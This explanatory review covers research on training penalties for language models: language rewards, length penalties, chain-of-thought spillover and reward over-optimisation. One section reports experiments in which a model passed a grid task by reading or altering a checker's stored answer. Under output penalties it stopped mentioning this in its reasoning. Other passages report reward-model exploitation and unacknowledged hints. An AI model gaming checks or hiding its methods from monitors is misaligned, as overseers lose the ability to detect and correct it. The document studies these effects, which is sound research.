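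### Rewarding a single language

A reader usually wants reasoning in a language they can read, and reasoning models don't always provide it. R1-Zero, for instance, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the R1 paper, describe the remedy they used for R1:

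language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

The language reward, equal to the share of words in the right language, was added directly to the rest of the reward, so it acts as a surface penalty on every word from another language. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution with a tenth of its words in the wrong language earns 1.9 in total. A correct solution written entirely in the wrong language earns 1.0, the same as a wrong answer written entirely in the right language.

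Guo and colleagues report that the language reward slightly reduced performance, which they accepted because people find the output more readable. The loss appeared in a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, where coding scores fell slightly and mathematics scores stayed about the same. The main model's results don't isolate the reward's effect, because the developers also fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable solutions before reinforcement learning with the reward. Its AIME 2024 score was 77.9% as R1-Zero, 59.0% after the fine-tuning and 74.0% after that reinforcement learning.

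### Preventing a bilingual model from switching

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave QwQ-32B-Preview the MATH-500 problems in Chinese, and it switched languages in 77.4% of its responses. When they blocked all English tokens during generation, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0017).

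Some of the blocked English was useful. The model used "undefined" for division by zero, which is a single token and less ambiguous than the Chinese options, and it used English names for theorems and methods. It also began checks with English phrases such as "wait a minute" and "maybe". A language ban therefore also blocks some reflection words, which may explain part of the loss. If the ban doesn't exempt formulas, another part could come from blocking their commands and variable names, which use the same letters as English.

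On fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, however, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it had seen such problems mostly in Chinese and switched to its weaker language out of habit. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help. Using it to guide language choice raised accuracy by 2.92 points, which suggests that the model's own switching is useful on average but far from optimal.

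Counts of language mixing in finished responses are less informative. *Logic-RL* (2025) found that mixing was associated with worse reasoning on its logic puzzles. *x1* (2026), which trains a model to choose its thinking language, found slightly larger gains on problems where mixing had increased. As with reflection words, problem difficulty could distort such counts, so neither finding shows what a penalty would do.

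### Languages the model knows less well

Requiring a model to reason in a particular language does more harm to its reasoning when that language isn't one of its strongest. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. Instructing a model to think in a given language often failed, but when they also began its reasoning with a sentence in that language, the model nearly always continued in it.

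| Model and test | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B, AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B, GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B, MGSM | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B, MGSM | 83.2% → 97.0% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% |

The largest distilled model lost no accuracy on MGSM, a set of grade-school problems in several languages. But it already reasoned in the requested language 94% of the time, so the added sentence had little to change. The 14-billion-parameter model initially did so less often, and it lost 4.2 points on the same easy problems. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on as few as 100 examples in a language also made it reason in that language more often, but Qi and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy too.

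Reinforcement learning without a language reward can change the language a model reasons in. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers. Between steps 100 and 250, the reasoning switched abruptly to English while accuracy rose. English attempts succeeded more often, so training reinforced them. Adding a language-consistency reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose less.

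In the paper, the model also stayed in Ukrainian when its training rollouts were made less random, either with a lower temperature or by sampling only from the most likely tokens (top-p).

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH-500 accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
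| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% | 83.2% |

On GSM8K, the runs that stayed in Ukrainian kept 61% to 69% of the gain from training, but on the harder MATH-500 they kept at most 15%. Making rollouts less random also means they explore fewer solutions, which could explain some of the shortfall. Still, the pattern fits the results of Qi and colleagues, where performance fell most on hard problems.

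The language of a model's reasoning can matter even when the steps are the same, partly because models make better use of English reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated a model's Swahili and Telugu reasoning into English and gave it back to the model, which then usually answered more accurately than with the original text. However, *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites work by Tam and colleagues in which requiring models to use the language of the question lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks but helped on questions about a particular culture.

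### Passing the language check

A language reward can fail to keep a model in the target language if the measurement is crude. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a model called M-Thinker with a reward for staying in the language of the question. Without this reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. However, the reward scored each response as a whole, and *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker's supposed target-language reasoning frequently contained Chinese and English words, with just enough of the right language to pass the detector. The word share that Guo and colleagues used is harder to game, because every foreign word lowers it.

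A model that is free to reason in any language may still answer in the wrong one, even when the prompt specifies the language of the answer. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested such a prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On the hardest problems, the model answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of the eight languages tested.

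## What else changes when a surface feature is penalised in training?

A penalty in training changes parameters that the model uses for all its text, so it can affect text that the developer didn't mean to penalise. Penalising a word in the final answer can also remove it from the chain of thought, an effect called *spillover*. A length penalty on mathematics can change how a model looks for a spelling mistake or rewrites a program. In several of these cases, the model still solved the task because it could use another word or method.

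### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Users mostly read the final answer, so a developer may want to penalise a phrase there and leave the chain of thought alone. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from 2025, explains why the two are hard to separate. The researchers used Reinforce, in which, as in GRPO, a single score multiplies the push, or gradient, towards every part of a rollout. If that score is a task reward minus a penalty on the answer, the update for one rollout is

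update = (task reward − penalty) × (push towards the chain of thought + push towards the answer)

The penalty depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both pushes.

A penalty applied only to the answer can also change the reasoning, because the answer depends on the reasoning before it. A model that has used a word in its reasoning is more likely to use it again in the answer. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, minus 0.5 if it contains the word "detector". The answer contains the word 80% of the time when the chain of thought does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A correct rollout then gets an average reward of 0.6 with the word in its reasoning and 0.9 without it, so training will favour reasoning without the word.

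Spillover can also happen because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. An easy way to make "detector" rarer in answers is to lower its logit everywhere, including in the reasoning. The gradient from the answer tokens can do this by itself, even if the penalty doesn't affect the gradient from the reasoning tokens.

### What disappeared from the reasoning

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on text puzzles. In one, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a "shiny metal cube", and learns which ones activate a detector. It must then predict whether a new object will activate it and briefly explain its answer. The penalty counted the word "detector" only in the final answer and explanation, but the word could also disappear from the chain of thought. The model can reason without the word, for example by writing that the cube "activates it", so its disappearance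 doesn't necessarily mean that a reasoning step is missing.

In another task, the model had to find the size of the largest island of 1s in a grid and submit it to a checking program. The program's file stored an answer labelled "ground truth", which the researchers had altered so that an honest solution would always fail. To succeed, the model had to read the stored answer or change the file. When training penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the chain of thought, and the model typically wrote "answer" instead. The success rate did not change.

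The researchers then replaced the phrase count with a language model that judged whether the output talked about reading the file. This penalises meaning rather than a surface feature, so the model can't avoid the penalty by using synonyms. With this penalty, the success rate fell from 93.8% to 82.6%. Early in training, the chains of thought openly mentioned the file. Later, the model attempted the grid puzzle again without mentioning the file. Some of the failures may be honest answers, which the altered task counts as wrong. In one run with four times as much training, the success rate reached 87% and the reasoning mentioned the file even less, so part of the loss may be temporary.

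A whole intermediate step disappeared in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, the follow-up paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find the derivative of a polynomial and write it as a product of factors. There are two ways to do this. Take this invented example:

x⁴ + 2x³ − 3x² − 4x + 4 = (x − 1)²(x + 2)²

If the model differentiates the left side term by term, it gets 4x³ + 6x² − 6x − 4, which it must then factor. If it applies the product rule to the right side, it reaches 2(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 1) without writing out the expanded derivative.

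The prompt included examples that used the product rule, but the model didn't follow them before training. When training penalised the expanded derivative in the output, the derivative also disappeared from the chain of thought, and the model still solved the task. The researchers interpret this as a real change in the kind of reasoning rather than hidden reasoning. This is somewhat uncertain because they detected the derivative by exact text matching, which could miss the same terms in another order.

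### Small models and artificial tasks

One objection from readers of the research note was that a model as small as Qwen3-4B may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, in which case spillover is to be expected. Larger models with more reasoning training may separate the two better. The follow-up paper used models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle the question for much larger ones.

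The tasks are also artificial. In the grid task, the model could earn a reward only by cheating, the same trick worked every time, and the trick required little reasoning. However, "detector" and "ground truth" were the first words the researchers tried; they didn't search for words that would produce the effect.

They agreed with another objection, that penalising a single word gives weak evidence because the model can satisfy the penalty by lowering one logit everywhere. This was their main reason for also testing the judge.

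When a model replaces penalised words with synonyms, it is harder to tell what the penalty has removed. One commenter described a related experiment that penalised a small set of names in a task about what different characters know. The model learned to write nicknames or filler tokens instead, even for names that had not appeared in training, and its reasoning could depend on these substitutes. Someone who counted only the original names might have concluded that the model had stopped keeping track of the characters.

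None of these experiments penalised a connective or a reflection word in the answer. The model could replace the expanded derivative with another method, just as it can replace "therefore". Without another method, rollouts that omitted the derivative would have failed and lost the task reward, which would have counteracted the spillover. A strong enough penalty could still outweigh the task reward, as a strong length penalty can.

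### Two remedies and their costs

The first remedy is to use two models, one that writes the chain of thought and one that writes the answer. The researchers call them the *mind* and the *face*. A penalty on the answer then can't affect the reasoning through shared parameters. But both models have to be in memory, and the face must process the whole chain of thought before it can start the answer. According to the research note, this takes at most twice the usual computing power. In the grid task with the judge, runs with two models of the same size took 30% longer. A smaller model for the answers might reduce this.

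In the detector puzzle, using separate models sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied greatly from run to run. The researchers take the remaining spillover as some evidence for the other cause, since the model that wrote the reasoning was still rewarded more when its reasoning led to answers without the word.

The second remedy, *reward targeting*, removes the penalty from the push towards the chain of thought:

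update = task reward × push towards the chain of thought + (task reward − penalty) × push towards the answer

In the earlier example, reasoning would now earn 1 whether or not it contained "detector". This takes almost no extra computation, but when one model writes both texts, the penalty can still have an effect through the shared parameters.

The abstract of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* claims that the remedies improve on regular training in both task performance and how much the reasoning reveals. This holds for two of the paper's three tasks. In the grid task, the two remedies together eliminated the spillover and kept the reward high. In the polynomial task, most of the expanded derivatives reappeared without lowering the reward. In the third task, where the prompt gave the answer as a hint and the penalty discouraged mentioning the hint, each remedy alone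 lowered the reward, and the two together brought it close to zero.

### Shortcuts outside the training problems

A length penalty usually covers the whole response, so its side effects are more likely to show up on other kinds of task. In early 2026, two researchers looked for such effects by training Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with the sigmoid length rule from Arora and Zanette (2025), *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. Their most compressed model wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original.

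Accuracy on AIME 2025 held steady during training. But each checkpoint attempted each of the 30 problems only once, so a score near the original model's published 65.6% has a standard error of almost 9 points, and a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

A spelling test showed a clearer change. The model received a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and had to count the spelling errors. Before training with the penalty, the model went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with a penalty strength of 0.4, it was right in 84 of 100. In 8 of the 16 wrong attempts, it went through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

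A length penalty tends to remove work like word-by-word spelling checks. Reading out a correctly spelled word changes nothing, so almost every step of the word-by-word method has a necessity of zero, and the one step that matters looks like the rest. The model also chose the paragraph method at the start of its reasoning, before it had read anything closely. The penalty had changed which method it chose as well as how much it then wrote.

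When the researchers asked the trained model to work step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had not lost the ability. A user who knows about the problem can avoid it by including the same request in a prompt.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one text with one error. The fall of 10 points is about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance but not conclusive. The baseline was the model before any of this training, so the rest of the reinforcement learning, rather than the length penalty, may have caused some or all of the fall.

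The researchers also tested the model on rewriting code, this time including a version trained without a length penalty. In each task, the model had to turn one method of a class (a group of functions called methods) into a separate function and return the complete code. On two of the tasks, the most compressed model's success rate fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped where the extracted method had been, leaving out the methods that followed.

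None of the missing methods needed any changes. To test whether the model would also skip necessary edits, the researchers reordered the class so that a later method had to call the new function. The model's success rate then recovered completely. It seems to have left out only text it would have copied unchanged, which is sensible if the user just wants to see the edits. But the request was for complete code, and someone who pasted the response over the original file would lose working methods.

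The length rule counted tokens in the answer as well as in the chain of thought, which may be why the answer lost text. Counting only the reasoning tokens might prevent this, although the answer could still get somewhat shorter because the same parameters produce both. A language model that read the chains of thought couldn't tell when the trained model was going to leave methods out.

Elsewhere the changes were small. When a language model compared how versions trained with and without the penalty answered 100 real user requests, it found no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, three penalised models gave more blunt refusals and fewer explained ones, but the overall refusal rate changed little. Blunt refusals are shorter, so the models may have carried over a tendency to be brief from mathematics.

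### Does shorter reasoning acknowledge hints less often?

Developers also read chains of thought to look for misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning generally made misbehaviour easier to detect. But researchers disagree about whether a length penalty makes a chain of thought less likely to show what influenced the answer.

In the usual test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it. The score is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

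Arora and Zanette ran this test with 5,000 MMLU questions on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They counted an acknowledgement if the reasoning contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

| Model | Switched answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.2% |
| Penalty strength 0.05 | 58.3% |
| Penalty strength 0.1 | 48.0% |
| Penalty strength 0.2 | 51.8% |
| Penalty strength 0.4 | 51.5% |
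| Model without reasoning training | 30.1% |

They concluded that more compression generally makes the reasoning less faithful, meaning that it shows less of what really influenced it. All four penalised models scored below the original, but the lowest score came at a penalty strength of 0.1, not at the strongest penalty.

The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B in 2026 reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter definition of acknowledgement. They counted a hint as acknowledged only if a language model judged that the reasoning used it as a reason for the answer. This excludes some cases that the word search counts, such as when a model mentions the professor's view, says it must reason independently and then gives the professor's answer. By this definition, acknowledgements became more frequent as the penalty grew stronger in Arora and Zanette's own models, in Qwen3-4B and in an 8-billion-parameter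 model from Nvidia.

Both results can be true. For example, out of 100 switched answers, the original model might mention the hint in 60 and give it as a reason in 20, while the penalised model mentions it in 50 and gives it as a reason in 30. The 2026 researchers also repeated the looser count and got results close to Arora and Zanette's for all but one model, so the different definitions seem to explain most of the disagreement. The stricter definition is more useful for finding out why the model chose D, because it is misleading to mention the hint and then claim to have chosen independently. However, applying this definition relies on another language model's judgement.

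Models might mention the hint less often because they use fewer reflection words. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports that models often bring up the hint just after "Wait", while rechecking their reasoning. Arora and Zanette counted phrases that mark three kinds of behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500.

| Average per response | Original | Penalty strength 0.1 | Penalty strength 0.4 |
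|---|---|---|---|
| Going back ("wait", "actually") | 19.1 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Checking ("check", "verify") | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Trying another approach ("alternatively") | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

With a penalty strength of 0.1, responses were 30% shorter and accuracy was 1% lower. Phrases for backtracking fell by 48%, much more than length did, while phrases for checking fell by about a third and phrases for trying another approach by only 16%. If the same happens on questions with hints, the model has fewer occasions to mention the professor. But this explanation may not apply to every model. In the 2026 experiment, "wait" was about as frequent per token with the penalty as without it among Qwen3-4B's answers that followed the hint.

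Nobody has a good explanation for the rise under the stricter definition either. The original model's shorter responses may already have acknowledged hints more often, and training may have made such responses more common. To test this, the researchers estimated how often the original model would acknowledge hints if its responses had the same lengths as the penalised model's. For the strongest penalty, the change in length left about 59% of the rise unexplained.

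They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant influence, wording the question both ways because models tend to favour either yes or no. The penalised model reported the influence more often than the original model did, even when both read the same chain of thought written by the original. The penalty had therefore changed how the model answered questions about reasoning that the penalty had not shortened.

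Comparisons are difficult because results depend on the hint's wording and position. The 2026 researchers had to try the hint in several places in the prompt to reproduce Arora and Zanette's scores, and the scores varied considerably with its position. *Unspoken Hints* found that models often mentioned hints given as equations but used plain answers without mentioning them. Models also acknowledged hints more openly when the prompt appealed to their tendency to please than when it presented the answer as leaked.

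## How does this harm differ from reward over-optimisation?

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training or selection pushes a model so far towards an imperfect measure of quality that true quality falls. Quality usually rises at first, then falls further as the push continues. A surface penalty can lower quality from the start, because it removes text that the answer needs. The two problems need different remedies, but they can occur together and produce similar results.

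### A gain followed by a loss

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of advice or a summary. To score responses like these, developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its scores contain errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to systematically measure how these errors affect a model optimised for the scores.

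Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Each smaller model was a *proxy*, an imperfect substitute for the gold reward. They then selected responses with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and recorded how the gold reward changed.

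One way to do this is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the chosen responses become less typical of the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this shift. It is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, and found that this curve fitted the results:

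gain in gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5, where the gain is 2.5, and returns to its starting level at d = 10. Beyond that, the chosen responses are worse than ordinary ones.

These round numbers make the curve easy to follow, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion responses to reach d = 5. If b is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

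For reinforcement learning, the formula that best fit the gold reward was d × (a − b × ln d). The coefficient b was smaller for larger proxy reward models, and training the proxies on more comparisons also helped. Adding a penalty on KL divergence to the reward had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls, rather than levelling off, because the proxy becomes less reliable as responses move away from those it learned from. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. They reach this view because random errors don't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

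The same can happen with a phrase. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to responses containing apologies. The model being trained kept exploiting this, and the reinforcement learning collapsed.

### Later measurements

Later work has found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. In best-of-n sampling, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the usual decline at large n, but performance kept improving with more pessimistic scoring.

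A decline isn't inevitable, however. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, true quality in best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n increases. It can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer who has true quality scores for some responses can search for the best n and stop there.

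How far it is safe to go also depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for the largest gain that M comparisons can support:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and the KL divergence)

They tested the formula's dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%, so far more data lets a developer optimise only slightly further. The formula fitted the results closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The gold standard was again a reward model rather than people.

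### Harm without an early gain

When Wang, Feng and colleagues banned reflection words, three Qwen3 models immediately lost 13 to 17 points on AIME 2025. The ban involved no reward model or training, so the models were not exploiting a reward, and stopping training earlier could not have prevented the loss.

Over-optimisation doesn't require training either, since best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. The model writes every candidate as it usually would, and choosing among a few of them normally helps if the proxy is reasonably accurate. The harm comes with many candidates, because the highest-scoring response is increasingly likely to be one that the proxy overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A ban, by contrast, changes any response that would have contained a banned word, even when the model writes only one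 response.

An immediate decline still does not prove that a penalty has removed a needed step. It is also one of Khalaf and colleagues' four cases, and occurs when the proxy scores worse responses higher from the start. A program that always kept the shorter of two solutions to a hard problem could cause such a decline, because the shorter one may be a guess.

In reinforcement learning, the harm usually takes longer to appear because each update is small. But even the first update can be in the wrong direction, as in the *DRPO* example where a length penalty gave a correct response a negative advantage. Better preference data wouldn't fix this, because the answer check was already accurate.

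### When the penalty becomes the target

A length penalty in training is also a proxy, because the developer wants reasoning without waste but the reward measures shortness. If training pursues shortness for too long, the quality of the reasoning can rise or level off and then fall, as it does in reward over-optimisation.

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with the sigmoid length rule at a fixed strength of 0.2. Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps. The table compares a model from before the collapse, one trained for longer, and one trained for that same longer period with their method, GRPO-λ.

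| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average, five tests | Length compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.4% | 93.4% | 74.1% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Length penalty, before collapse | 95.4% | 94.2% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 55% |
| Length penalty, trained longer | 94.6% | 86.0% | 32.1% | 68.5% | 10% |
| GRPO-λ, trained longer | 95.5% | 96.0% | 74.4% | 83.4% | 53% |

On AIME 2024, responses shrank from 15,326 tokens to 2,037, and the model lost more than half its accuracy. A tester who used only GSM8K would have missed this.

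The length penalty can do this much damage even though it never subtracts more than 0.2 from the reward for a correct answer. One likely reason is that it compares each response with the current average length. A correct response one standard deviation shorter than average gets a reward of 0.946, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.854. Shorter responses therefore get more reward on average if their success rate is at least about 90% of that of longer responses. Once the model has switched to shorter responses, the average length falls, and the penalty then favours even shorter ones on the same terms. Five such steps, each reducing accuracy by a tenth of its current value, would leave 59% of the original accuracy.

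In the failure that Gao and colleagues measured, the proxy was an inaccurate measure of quality. Here the program measures both correctness and length exactly, but the reward lets the model repeatedly trade some of one for the other.

GRPO-λ applies the length penalty only to the fifth of problems in each batch with the highest share of correct rollouts, and rewards only correctness on the rest. Dai and colleagues report that at about 94% accuracy on AMC 2023, the model needed roughly 5,000 tokens with GRPO-λ and 7,000 with the ordinary penalty. The gain therefore doesn't come only from shortening responses more slowly, though that may also have kept the model from reaching harmfully short responses so far.

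*Step-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar contrast. With a fixed length penalty, accuracy on its validation problems fell from about 82% to 74% as responses became shorter. Its own method shortened responses from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 while accuracy stayed near 82%. The paper credits a penalty that depends on the other rollouts in the group, but such a penalty can't be enough by itself, because the rule that led to collapse in Dai and colleagues' experiment also depended on the group.

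### When the reward model favours length

A length penalty can also correct over-optimisation if the model has been writing more only because the reward model gives long responses higher scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* how large the effect of length could be. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To separate length from other improvements, they compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length.

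| Data | Tokens before and after training | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

*Win rates are against the model before this training.*

The length rule did about as well as the reward model. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but length alone didn't determine their choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the untrained model won only 48% of comparisons, although those responses were longer than the ones from the model trained with the length rule.

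Correcting the length bias was difficult. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty, training failed on two of the three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty shortened responses from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter responses won only 44% of comparisons with those from the unpenalised model. They also balanced the WebGPT data so that the preferred response was no longer usually the longer one. This removed the reward model's bias towards length, but its accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little apart from length.

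In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper's method rescales rewards by length relative to the group. With this method, responses averaged 1,178 tokens and the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length under ordinary GRPO was unnecessary for the higher score.

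Another approach is to correct the reward model's scores directly. *CoLD* (2025), which removes length bias from models that score steps in mathematics, lists several earlier methods, including one that subtracts from each score the estimated average reward of responses of similar length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested Zeyu Huang and colleagues' version of this method on five reward models. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

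But after the correction, the four state-of-the-art reward models preferred shorter responses among those to the same prompt, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias. On GSM8K, all five reward models preferred longer responses, and these four did so more strongly than before. Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so this is the preference that affects the model. With one reward model, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points.

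*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a probe, a simple detector, to find a pattern associated with length inside the reward model, then removes that pattern's contribution. On responses unlike those used to build the probe, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 in one reward model and did not change significantly in two others. When Lamparth and colleagues tested the method, true quality still improved with four of five reward models.

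Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using a reward model and subtracting a length penalty. They compared penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens, with four 600-step runs for each.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
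| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues think the model learned another way to score well with the reward model. Expressions of doubt take up space, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution* and distinguish it from over-optimisation of a fixed reward, because it comes from changing the reward and can appear after moderate training. This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the 15-point loss of accuracy, which may also have occurred because the penalty removed text that helped the model find the answer.

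Scores on a fixed set of responses provably can't show whether a correction has worked, because the same scores are compatible with success, a new bias or a loss of quality. A developer has to measure the responses the model writes after training, including features the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

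### Tests that tell them apart

Three tests help identify why quality fell. The developer can vary the penalty's strength while keeping the amount of training fixed, vary the amount of training at one strength, or put a missing step back into the reasoning.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the strength | Quality falls even without the penalty, while the reward rises | Over-optimisation of the original reward | Stop earlier or improve the reward model |
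| | Quality falls only with the penalty | The penalty | Weaken it or exempt the text the model needs |
| | A weak penalty helps and a strong one harms | A useful correction taken too far | Use the weaker penalty |
| Vary the training | Quality holds or rises, then falls | Too much pursuit of the reward or penalty | Keep an earlier version of the model |
| | Quality is lower from the first measurement | Early loss of needed text, or a reward that favours worse responses | Change the rule or the reward |
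| Restore the step | Accuracy returns | The model can use the step but no longer writes it | Allow the step or ask for it |
| | Accuracy stays low | Lost ability, or a different cause | Return to an earlier version and retrain |

Lamparth and colleagues' experiment is an example of the first test. After 600 training steps without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence were still at the original model's level, so over-optimisation of the original reward can't explain the change. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, an example of the second test, an earlier version of the model was as accurate as the original and wrote about half as much.

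Neither test is conclusive alone, because a weak penalty can eventually have the same effect as a strong one. Dai and colleagues' rule subtracted less than 0.2 from the reward for any correct answer, but accuracy still collapsed with longer training. It therefore helps to compare runs at the same response length as well as at the same training step. If accuracy depends only on length, the responses have probably become too short for the problems. If one run is more accurate than another at the same length, as with GRPO-λ, the way training shortened the reasoning also matters.

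When a penalty acts only during generation, the developer has no training to vary but can switch the penalty off and rerun the same prompts, sampling each several times.

Restoring a step needs more care. Suppose a penalised model stops after line 3 of the lamp solution and answers 24. Adding all of line 4 would probably lead it to 21, but that line contains the number 42, which gives the model part of the answer. Adding only "Wait" is a fairer test, because the model still has to notice the broken lamps. The developer should also try a neutral word such as "Next" in the same place, because any added word gives the model another chance to correct itself. If "Wait" restores the answer more often than "Next", the model can still make the correction, and removing the penalty on the word may be enough. If only the complete line works, the model can still use a correction but may no longer find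 one itself, and it probably needs more training on problems where its first attempt goes wrong.
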